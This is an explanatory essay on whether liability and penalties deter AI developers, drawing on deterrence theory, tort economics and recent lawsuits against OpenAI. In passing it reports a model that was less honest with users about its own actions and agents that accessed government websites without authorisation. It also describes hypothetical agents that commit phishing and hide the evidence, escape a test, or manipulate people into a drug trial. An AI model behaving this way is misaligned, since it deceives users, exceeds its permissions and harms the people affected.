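# Do liability and penalties deter companies that build advanced AI?

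## What would it mean for an AI company to be deterrable?

Deterrence occurs when a threatened sanction leads someone to refrain from an act or take more care over it. The Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria set out the idea in the 1760s, writing about crime. It also underlies much of the law that now applies to AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models. People harmed by these companies can sue them, and public authorities can fine or prosecute them. It is much less certain whether the companies act differently as a result, because the direct evidence is recent and consists mostly of individual cases.

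A legal threat could affect a company's decision about when to release a model. In May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio. The Sun Journal reported that testers compressed its safety evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, though the staff expected the model to pass. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that a spokesman conceded the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their law firm Edelson PC, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May to beat Google by a day, and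 that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). None of the sources cited here reports that a court has found this true. OpenAI denies liability and attributes the death at least partly to the teenager's "misuse" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

A legal threat could have entered that decision as a cost of launching sooner. Suppose an extra month of testing lowers the probability of having to pay for some serious harm from p₀ to p₁, the payment would be S, and the month costs the company D in lost sales and lost ground to Google. The expected sanction, which is the size of a sanction multiplied by the probability of having to bear it, then falls by (p₀ − p₁) × S. A company that cares only about money waits if that reduction exceeds D. In an invented example, testing cuts the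 probability from 3 to 1 percent and the payment would be $1 billion. The month then reduces expected liability by $20 million, and the company launches at once if waiting costs more than that. A fine for skipping the tests would also be a cost of launching sooner, but a regulator could impose it even if nobody came to harm.

### Liability and penalties

Liability is a legal duty to pay people one has harmed, who usually enforce it themselves through a private lawsuit. A penalty is a fine or other sanction that a public authority imposes or asks a court to impose. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses both, along with regulation that prescribes safety practices in advance, as ways the law can reach AI developers. Public authorities use penalties to enforce such regulation, while a company owes damages when it harms someone, whether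 or not it broke a rule.

In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought complaints against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Public authorities can ask for more than money. In September, Florida's attorney general had requested a temporary injunction, a court order pending trial, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. For a company racing its rivals, such an order might well hurt more than a fine.

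Most liability rests on negligence, under which a company pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts in the United States judge what is reasonable partly by statutes and industry standards, so a developer that skips a test its competitors all run has a weak defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites a contested formula under which conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of a loss, L is its size and B is the benefit of the conduct. It warns that developers may argue that the benefits of AI agents far outweigh even large risks. That argument is weaker under the more usual reading of the formula, in which B is the burden of taking the precaution. The risk is then weighed against the burden of, for example, one more month of testing, and the benefits of AI to the world count only to the extent that the extra month delays them.

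Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it caused, whether or not it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think advanced AI development could conceivably be added, but they say courts seldom add new activities. Product liability, the law on defective goods, mixes strict and negligence-like rules and varies by state. The Raine complaint pleads both strict product liability and negligence. Whether the strict rules apply to chatbots is disputed. In three other cases, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

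Under negligence, a company that has tested its model adequately is not liable even if the model later does damage. Under strict liability, the company pays for the damage however much it tested, so it has to consider how much testing is worthwhile and also whether to release the model so widely, or at all. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), the standard view in the economic analysis of law is that negligence encourages care, while strict liability also affects how much of the hazardous activity takes place.

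### Deterrence and deterrability

Criminologists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Nagin explains in *Deterrence* that general deterrence is the effect of the threat of punishment on anyone who might offend, while specific deterrence is the effect of actual punishment on the offender who undergoes it. It would be general deterrence if Anthropic lengthened its testing after reading the complaint against OpenAI, and specific deterrence if OpenAI did so after paying damages. But Nagin's review of the research found that imprisonment, compared with milder sanctions, leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly raises it. A company could likewise learn from a cheap settlement that it can afford lawsuits, though that is an inference from people to firms.

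The threat has three dimensions: certainty (how likely a sanction is), severity (how large) and celerity (how swift). Nagin stresses that certainty is a chain of probabilities, since the authorities must catch, convict and sentence an offender. In a lawsuit over an AI model, the victim must notice the harm, trace it to the model, decide to sue, and win or settle. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four is about 6 percent. Tracing the harm may be the least likely step. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give the example of a woman who never learns that a thief used an AI system to steal her bank login. Sanctions can also be slow, since a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and the Raines filed their suit fifteen months after GPT-4o's launch. Such delay favours the defendant, because paying later is always cheaper than paying early.

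Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters individuals more than the severity of the punishment. One explanation he offers is that informal sanctions, such as censure and lost social standing, can begin with the arrest. A company might face similar sanctions when a lawsuit is announced, well before any verdict.

All of this concerns the threat, with little about the person or company being threatened. In 2010 the criminologist Bruce Jacobs distinguished deterrence from deterrability. He defined deterrence as the process in which would-be offenders weigh risks against rewards before they act, and deterrability as their capacity or willingness to do that weighing. He thought criminology had badly neglected deterrability.

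Applied to a company, the distinction separates two failures that look identical from outside. In one, OpenAI's managers work out the likely cost of a lawsuit, find it smaller than the cost of delay, and launch. They are deterrable, and a larger or likelier sanction would move them. In the other, nobody does the sum, or somebody does and the person who sets the date ignores it. Raising the fine then achieves nothing. Capacity, for a company, would mean that someone with a grasp of the legal risk sees the test plan before the launch date is fixed. It would also mean having a usable estimate, which is hard to come by while courts have decided so little about general-purpose models. Willingness would mean that the estimate can actually change the date. (In people, traits such as present orientation, the habit of giving little weight to later consequences, bear on both.)

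### The company, its executives and its engineers

The people who weigh the risk of a sanction may not be the ones who bear it. The Raine complaint alone names three OpenAI entities, Altman personally, up to ten unidentified executives, managers and engineers, and up to ten unidentified investors as defendants.

When an AI company pays damages, its owners bear the loss, but its executives choose the launch date. Those executives may gain from growth this year and leave before a court rules, so a sanction large enough to matter to the company may not deter them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines whether insurers could act as safety regulators for AI developers, treats managers' incentives and short-term profits as a separate problem from a firm's inability to pay. Dismissal or a personal lawsuit affects an executive directly, while a fine on the company affects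 them only through the board, their bonus or the share price.

Engineers run the tests and write up the results. They can object, resign or talk to a regulator, but they seldom make the final decision on a release. The complaint alleges that safety staff at OpenAI asked for more time and the chief executive refused. If so, threatening those staff with heavier penalties would have changed nothing. It also alleges that other employees authorised the shortened testing. Engineers may therefore include some people whom the threat of personal penalties would have deterred, as well as those who were already asking for more time.

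### More care, less activity, avoidance

A developer that responds to the threat of liability or penalties can take more care, for example by spending another month on red teaming or strengthening safeguards against misuse. It can also do less of the risky activity by releasing the model to fewer users, keeping minors off it or shelving it. Over-deterrence occurs when the threat is so strong that it also stops conduct whose benefits outweigh the harm it risks.

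A developer can also practise avoidance, which reduces the chance or cost of being sanctioned without reducing the harm. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) suggests that even a negligence rule might produce more boilerplate warnings about trusting the system instead of work on accuracy or safety. It also gives an example from defamation law. If a court finds a developer at fault for a false statement only once a human at the company has had notice of the problem, the developer might be safer from liability with no channel for complaints.

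Liability could have the same perverse effect on testing. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting what their models might do, because plaintiffs could later use the record to prove negligence. Longer testing creates more records, so a company advised to limit such evidence might test its models for less time, although the threat of liability ought to make it test for longer. Such a company would be deterrable in Jacobs's sense, since it weighs sanctions carefully, but this would not make the public any safer.

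### When a change of conduct counts as deterrence

Liability or a penalty deters a company only if the threat of it changes what the company does. Compliance alone does not show this, because a developer that would have tested for a month anyway also complies with a rule requiring a month of testing. Companies also take precautions out of conviction, or because customers dislike unreliable products. Reputation is harder to classify, because a lawsuit can deter a developer through the publicity it brings, but a developer that fears news reports of the harm itself would be just as careful with no law.

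OpenAI's handling of a later model shows how hard the test is to apply. On 28 September 2026, the day Florida filed its motion for an injunction, the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether a model follows human intentions, and it was less honest with users about its own actions.

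The coincidence of dates proves very little. OpenAI gave specific safety reasons for the delay. Its agents' unauthorised access to government websites had already come to light, and Florida's motion also cited attempts on such websites, so the incidents may have prompted both the delay and the motion. OpenAI's own statements also influenced the lawsuit. The motion used the company's public support for a slowdown, telling the court that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But Florida had been suing OpenAI since June, and a company in litigation has good reason to talk about safety rather than its legal concerns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then the October wave of lawsuits had added to OpenAI's legal exposure, but the company had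 also strengthened its safeguards, so it could have acted this way whether or not it feared lawsuits.

Criminologists faced the same difficulty. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s compared crime rates with punishment across American states, but Nagin explains that they could not separate cause from effect, because crime also influences punishment. Better studies look for a point where the threatened punishment rises sharply and little else changes. One that he praises examined offending in Florida around the eighteenth birthday, when people move to adult courts and face much harsher sanctions, and found no significant drop. A similar study of AI developers would need a law that takes effect on a known date and covers only some companies, along with records of how long each company tested its models before and after that date.

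Even then, the company has to perceive the threat. *Arrested Development*, an article on crime policy, quotes Nagin's warning that sanctions cannot deter unless policy can change how people perceive the risk, and reports that several studies found no link between actual and perceived risk. Those studies concerned individuals. A company with a legal department should be better informed, but that is a guess that still needs checking.

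Internal documents could settle whether liability deterred a company in a particular case. A memo showing that the company changed a launch date because of its lawyers' estimate of damages would be close to direct proof. Lawyers' advice is usually confidential, though, so the absence of a public memo is only weak evidence that none was written.

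## How is liability supposed to change a developer's precautions, and when does it fail?

Economists usually treat a threatened sanction as a price on harmful conduct. The best-known version comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers higher expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. Utility is the value someone places on an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is worth a loss of f, its expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Raising either p or f lowers that figure. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money it comes to Y − p × f, so the offence pays whenever the gain exceeds the expected sanction. (People who dislike risk, or who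 discount what happens later, respond differently to the same p and f.)

Becker thought offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs, so a theory of crime could do without inherited traits or psychological inadequacies. He also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the probability of punishment matters more than its size, which agrees with Nagin's later conclusion. Catching offenders costs money, so society's losses are smallest at some level of offending above zero, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. A regulator with few inspectors might be tempted to fine rarely and heavily. In the simplest version of the model, a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion fine deters a company as well as a 10 percent chance of a $100 million fine, provided the company can pay the larger fine.

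### Care and activity

Becker wrote about offences that the state wants to discourage, whereas accident liability applies to activities that society wants to continue as long as their benefits exceed their costs. In the standard model, which Shavell (1986) uses in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, an injurer spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes a loss L. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x) × L. It is lowest at the level of care x* where 1 + p′(x*) × L = 0, which means that the last dollar spent on care reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

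Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both care and accidents, so its costs equal society's and it chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts require x*, the injurer avoids liability by spending that much on care, so it again chooses x*. The two rules therefore produce the same care, assuming courts set the standard correctly and injurers pay what they owe.

Suppose an AI developer can install safeguards for $20 million a year that cut the yearly chance of its model causing a $5 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm falls from $50 million a year to $25 million, which is a larger saving than the safeguards cost, so the developer should install them. Strict liability gives it a direct reason to do so, because it must pay for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the developer is liable for leaving out a precaution if the expected harm the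 precaution would prevent (P × L) exceeds its burden (B). *Operational Agency* (2026) counts content filters, human oversight and limits on creating sub-agents as this burden.

Even with the safeguards, $25 million of expected harm remains each year. Suppose the model earns $30 million a year before any of these costs and has no other value to anyone. Under negligence, the developer pays for the safeguards, releases the model and keeps $10 million a year, although society loses $15 million. Under strict liability, it faces costs of $45 million a year, so it either withholds the model or finds a less dangerous way to sell it.

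Courts may also overlook decisions that economists would count as part of taking care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who argues for AI liability, compares the problem to a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether the driver needed an SUV. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer carried out the usual fine-tuning, red teaming and evaluations, but not whether it should have trained the system at all. If he is right, negligence liability gives a developer reason to match its competitors' precautions but little reason to invent better ones.

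### When the company escapes liability or cannot pay

So far the developer has paid for every harm the law assigns to it. Suppose liability is strict but victims have only a 40 percent chance of making it pay, because some never trace the harm to the model and others cannot prove the link. The safeguards still save society $25 million a year, but they save the developer only $10 million, so it does not install them.

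Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 2.5, which is 1 divided by 0.4. The developer would then owe $12.5 billion in the cases it loses, and the safeguards would again save it $25 million. Any multiplier above 2 would make these safeguards worth buying, but only 2.5 makes the developer's saving equal to society's for every possible safeguard.

If victims always win but the developer has only $3 billion, the safeguards reduce its expected payments by 0.5 percent of $3 billion, or $15 million, which is less than they cost. The other $2 billion in liability doesn't affect its decision. This is the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. He also describes an electricity company with $100 million that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Such a company may spend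 too little on safety, and it may also build the plant when it shouldn't be built at all.

| The developer's position | Most it would pay | Chance of paying | Yearly saving from safeguards | Installs them for $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $5 billion | 100% | $25 million | Yes |
| Often escapes liability | $5 billion | 40% | $10 million | No |
| Often escapes, damages multiplied by 2.5 | $12.5 billion | 40% | $25 million | Yes |
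| Has only $3 billion | $3 billion | 100% | $15 million | No |
| Has only $3 billion and often escapes | $3 billion | 40% | $6 million | No |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* criticizes scholars for using "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and proposes distinguishing insolvency from escaping liability. The distinction matters because, as the table shows, larger damages make up for a developer's chance of escaping liability but not for its lack of money.

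In the last row both failures occur together, and multiplying damages is useless because the developer could not pay even the original sum. John Coffee, a scholar of corporate law, called this the deterrence trap in a 1981 article on punishing corporations. The less often the authorities catch a company, the larger the fine has to be to deter it, until the necessary fine exceeds everything the company owns. In the example, the safeguards save the developer money only if the chance of paying, multiplied by the amount it can pay, exceeds $4 billion. A developer that is certain to pay must therefore be able to pay more than $4 billion before liability gives it a financial reason to adopt the safeguards. With a 40 percent chance of paying, the threshold rises to $10 billion, and with a 10 percent chance, to $40 billion.

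A negligence rule can help when a developer has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. If a developer with $3 billion omits the $20 million safeguards, it has a 1 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $30 million. If it installs them and the courts accept this as reasonable care, it owes nothing. The safeguards therefore save it $30 million under negligence, but would save it only $15 million under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that negligence begins to induce proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. But this advantage depends on courts finding the fault. If victims succeed only 40 percent of the time, the expected loss falls to $12 million, less than the safeguards cost, and the developer omits them under negligence too.

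Shavell's ranking also assumes that care takes effort rather than money, so taking care does not reduce the money available to victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. Most of an AI developer's precautions do cost money, mainly for salaries and computing, so Shavell's ranking is not settled for this industry. Shavell (2005) also notes that a later version of his model describes individuals, and that many of its conclusions, though not all, should carry over to firms.

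There is some evidence that the problem exists outside the models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that studies of environmental liability found strong signs of it, and treats compulsory insurance as the classic remedy because premiums turn a remote loss into a regular cost. For AI, the case is still an inference from companies' finances, and it is easiest to make for small firms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic instance, because the providers are often early-stage companies with limited funds whose potential liability far exceeds their assets. Many also limit their liability by contract. A large developer could presumably pay for a single death or a stolen bank balance, but it could not pay for a million deaths, which is Weil's example. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, it has no financial reason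 to care how much worse the harm might get.

### Weil's proposals

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two defects in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss, meant to punish or deter). He wants courts or legislatures to fix both. He is highly confident in this description of the law but admits that his remedies are much more controversial.

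Weil's first remedy is strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, like the liability for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which he helped to design, contains a narrower version. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides the evidence, so a careful user would neither prevent nor notice the crime. Under present law, the victims must show that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have stopped the crime, and they may be unable to identify one. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably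 have foreseen it.

Strict liability does not address harms too large for anyone to pay for, which are Weil's main concern. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. His second remedy makes developers pay for these risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The participants would recover their losses, and the punitive damages would reflect the chance that a system that deceives people might have done something far worse.

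The punitive damages needed for each near miss are easy to calculate if one knows how often near misses happen. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and no developer can pay more than $10 billion. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, a court can charge $5 billion for each one, and over time developers face the whole expected cost. If only 10 occur, the charge for each would have to be $500 billion, which no developer could pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil writes that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable value, but with 10 they are unlikely to work for the most extreme risks. In that case he would consider requiring official approval before release, as for medicines.

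A developer might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes that the damages formula give heavy weight to how much measures against the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is sensible in principle, but the court would have to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured.

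By early 2026, Weil had combined these ideas with compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) notice of a talk. He wants liability to be the main instrument of AI governance. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give it a secondary role, describing it as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) objects to that description in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

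Some developers have also said they prefer deterrence to rules, though in a weaker form. When California was considering SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced models, Anthropic asked legislators to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. According to Weil, Anthropic accepted that a developer should share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the disaster. Weil objects that best practice may be inadequate when safety is an unsolved research problem, and that nobody can sue after human extinction. The second objection is hard to answer. It follows directly from the judgment-proof problem, since a company that expects to pay damages only after a catastrophe knows it will be unable to pay them.

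### Uncertainty, courts and innovation

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues against relying on liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, also opposes relying on it and has argued for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Weil, Frazier holds that norms for AI are too new for tort law to rely on, that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply it consistently, and that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers.

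Ball argues that liability would leave the standards for advanced AI uncertain, because the first real ones would come from whichever cases happened to reach court, decided by judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled and so set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Weil thinks uncertainty about how dangerous AI is counts in favour of liability, because a regulator must judge the danger in advance, when experts disagree wildly about it, while a court can wait until someone is injured and then value the harm.

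Weil's reply works for ordinary damages, because a court can order a developer to compensate a phishing victim without estimating the risk of human extinction. It works much less well for his punitive damages, which are meant to deal with harms nobody could pay for. To set them, a court has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not occur and put a dollar value on it. Weil acknowledges that courts will need to estimate this risk and wants researchers to develop methods for doing so. Until those methods exist, the uncertainty objection is strongest against punitive damages.

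Even the simple multiplier in the example depends on the chance of liability, which courts would have to guess. If a court multiplies damages by 2.5 when the true chance is 80 percent, the developer has reason to spend up to $50 million on safeguards that prevent $25 million of harm, which is over-deterrence. If the true chance is 20 percent, the safeguards save the developer only $12.5 million in expected damages, so it still leaves them out.

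Ball's point about expertise applies mainly to negligence, under which a jury must decide how much testing was reasonable. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't have to decide that, but it must still decide whether the model caused the harm and set the damages. Weil adds that strict liability requires no particular compliance procedure, so a developer would not have to follow dozens of different state rules. Its expected liability could still differ from state to state, but it can add up those amounts and make one decision about its safeguards.

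Ball also complains that only about half of the money paid in tort litigation reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. That is a serious fault in a compensation system, but it matters less for deterrence, because a developer deciding on safeguards considers what it will have to pay, regardless of who receives it. High legal costs weaken deterrence only when they stop victims from suing, which lowers the chance of liability, as in the 40 percent case.

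Ball and Weil disagree more about people who misuse AI than about AI systems that misbehave on their own. Ball regards AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be just as mistaken to make an AI developer pay for whatever people do with the intelligence it sells. Yet he would hold OpenAI liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people, which is close to Weil's example of a phishing agent whose user did nothing wrong.

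In the economic model, liability for misuse depends on who can reduce the harm most cheaply. A phone company cannot easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but AI developers already build safeguards that refuse some dangerous requests. Weil uses this to distinguish AI from guns, since nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. Ball partly agrees. He writes that developers would deal with many kinds of misuse more efficiently, and that any sound system must make them bear some of the cost. He would do this through government-licensed private bodies that certify developers against technical standards. A certified developer would be safe from tort claims over its customers' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would give developers clearer rules, but once a developer had met its certifier's standard, liability would give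 it little reason to improve its safeguards against misuse. Weil rejected negligence because it has the same weakness.

Ball warns that a single bad ruling could set American developers back more than a month in a race with China in which every month matters. Weil answers that if AI is as beneficial as its supporters believe, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for its harms and continue at roughly the same pace. In that view, liability would slow developers only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when they should slow down.

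His answer holds if the developer collects most of the benefits. In the earlier example, the model earned $30 million a year and cost $45 million in safeguards and remaining harm. Suppose it is worth $60 million to society, but users and their employers enjoy half of that without paying. Society would gain $15 million a year from its release, but strict liability would stop the release because the developer would lose $15 million a year. Weil says companies undersupply safety research for the same reason, that they cannot capture its benefits, but he does not apply this reasoning to the models themselves. Nobody has measured how much of AI's value its developers capture, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it could be large for a general-purpose model that millions of people use cheaply or free.

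### Developer or operator?

Often another company or a professional between the developer and the victim could also have prevented the harm. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent marketed by the Chinese startup Monica AI that uses models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and hurt someone, Ball expects the victim would sue Anthropic, as the easiest target, however little Anthropic had contributed to the harm. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it.

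*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the choice between holding the developer liable and holding the operator liable, where the operator is the person who uses the system to make a decision. For instance, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that benefits her but sometimes harms the patient by more than the doctor gains. She can buy an AI system that recommends one of the two, but it sometimes hallucinates, and then its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. Checking the recommendation takes effort and catches a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the doctor cannot see whether it has.

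If the doctor is liable, she checks whenever checking is worthwhile and chooses the right treatment. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement she cannot observe. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor may stop checking, because she can pass the cost of a mistake to the developer by following the AI's advice. A doctor with a reputation to protect may instead avoid the AI and choose the safe treatment, because she knows she would not bother to check the AI's advice.

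Which effect matters more depends on how good the technology already is. Making the doctor liable can be better only when the system is of middling quality and liability leads her to do worthwhile checks. Once the system is accurate enough that she doesn't need to check it, making the developer liable is always better because it encourages further improvement. De Chiara and her colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. A legislature that makes hospitals liable today might therefore need to shift liability to developers later.

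Better checking can also make the developer less careful. Under developer liability, a small increase in accuracy reduces the developer's expected damages at a rate of q × H / 2 if the doctor does not check, where q is the chance that the risky treatment is harmful and H is the size of the harm. If she does check, the rate falls to (1 − m) × q × H / 2, because she catches a share m of the errors herself. With the values in one illustration by De Chiara and colleagues (q = 0.3, H = 20 and m = 0.8), the rate drops from 3 to 0.6, so liability gives the developer one fifth as much incentive to improve its system.

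Another option is to make the developer liable only if the doctor checked. This gives her a strong reason to check, though sometimes only to escape liability, and courts would need proof that she did. Splitting the damages gives each party a partial incentive. Making the doctor pay a larger share improves her decisions but weakens the developer's reason to invest.

The trade-off disappears if accuracy is public, because the doctor would then pay more for a better system and making her liable would give both sides the right incentives. Reliable independent testing could therefore partly substitute for developer liability, at least for professional customers who read the results. But when someone uses a chatbot alone and is the only person harmed, leaving him without a legal claim has the same effect in the model as operator liability. He has good reason to check what the system tells him,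 and the developer has no reason to improve accuracy that he cannot see.

These results are purely theoretical and assume that whoever is liable pays in full, which a small operator may be unable to do. De Chiara and her colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, which found that it may then be desirable to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability when several careless parties cause one indivisible harm. This rule lets the victim collect the whole sum from any of them, so if the operator is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss instead of the victim. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive already applies it to companies liable for the same damage. According to the study, the stronger incentives justify the risk of slower innovation by small and medium-sized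 developers. Joint liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem when the harm exceeds what all the liable parties together can pay.

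## Which traits make people respond to the threat of punishment?

The expected sanction, p × f, is the same whether a fine is due tomorrow or in five years, and it can be the same for a small chance of ruin as for a larger chance of a modest fine. People differ in how much they care about delay and risk, so two people who face the same threat may respond very differently.

Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the annual rate at which someone marks down future gains and losses. At a discount rate of r, a fine f due in t years is equivalent to a fine of f / (1 + r)ᵗ today. A $100 million fine due in five years is therefore equivalent to about $62 million today for a company that discounts at 10 percent a year, and about $33 million for one that discounts at 25 percent. For the fine to matter as much to the second company as to the first, a regulator would have to raise it to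 about $190 million.

The regulator could also act faster. If the fine fell due in two years instead of five, the weight the impatient company gives it would rise from $33 million to $64 million, while the weight the patient company gives it would rise only from $62 million to $83 million. The speed of punishment, or celerity, therefore matters most for people with a strong present orientation, which in this model means a high discount rate.

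### Risk, certainty and severity

Attitudes to risk can explain why certainty might deter people more than severity. Discounting does not explain it, because a 10 percent increase in either the chance or the size of a fine raises its discounted weight by 10 percent. Suppose a company with $100 million faces a 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine, and a regulator can double either the chance or the fine. Both changes raise the expected sanction from $5 million to $10 million. The table shows the most that each of three imaginary companies would pay to remove the threat. The risk-averse company's utility is the square root of its wealth, so each further dollar it loses lowers its utility by more. The risk-seeking company's utility is the square of its wealth, so each further dollar it loses lowers its utility by less.

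| Attitude to risk | 10% chance of $50 million | 20% chance of $50 million | 10% chance of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | $5.8 million | $11.4 million | $19.0 million |
| Risk-neutral | $5.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Risk-seeking | $3.8 million | $7.8 million | $5.1 million |

Becker proved that a 1 percent rise in the fine, f, deters risk-averse people more than a 1 percent rise in the probability of conviction, p, and that the reverse is true of risk-seekers. If Y is the offender's income before any fine and U is the utility he gets from income, the rise in p lowers his expected utility in proportion to U(Y) − U(Y − f), which is the utility he loses on conviction. The rise in f lowers it in proportion to f × U′(Y − f), which is what he would lose if every dollar of the fine hurt as much as the last one. This second amount is larger than the first for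 a risk-averse person, because the last dollar hurts him most, and smaller for a risk-seeker, because it hurts him least.

People with judicial experience believed that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. Becker inferred that, if this was true, offenders must like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. He also cited estimates for seven felonies, but they came from cross-state comparisons of the kind that Nagin criticises.

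Offenders who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity are not necessarily risk-seeking. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, point out that an offender who gets caught often loses what he gained as well as paying the penalty. Suppose a thief takes $100, has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, and would then have to return the money and pay a $200 fine. Doubling the chance adds $30 to his expected loss, whereas doubling the fine adds only $20. A thief who is indifferent to risk, or even slightly averse to it, will therefore respond more to the doubled chance of getting caught.

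Long prison sentences can be misleading in a similar way, because the extra years come last. For someone who discounts the future at 25 percent a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten increases its weight by about a third, while doubling the chance of prison doubles its weight. An offender who discounts future years in prison can therefore look as though he enjoys risk, as Mungan and Klick note.

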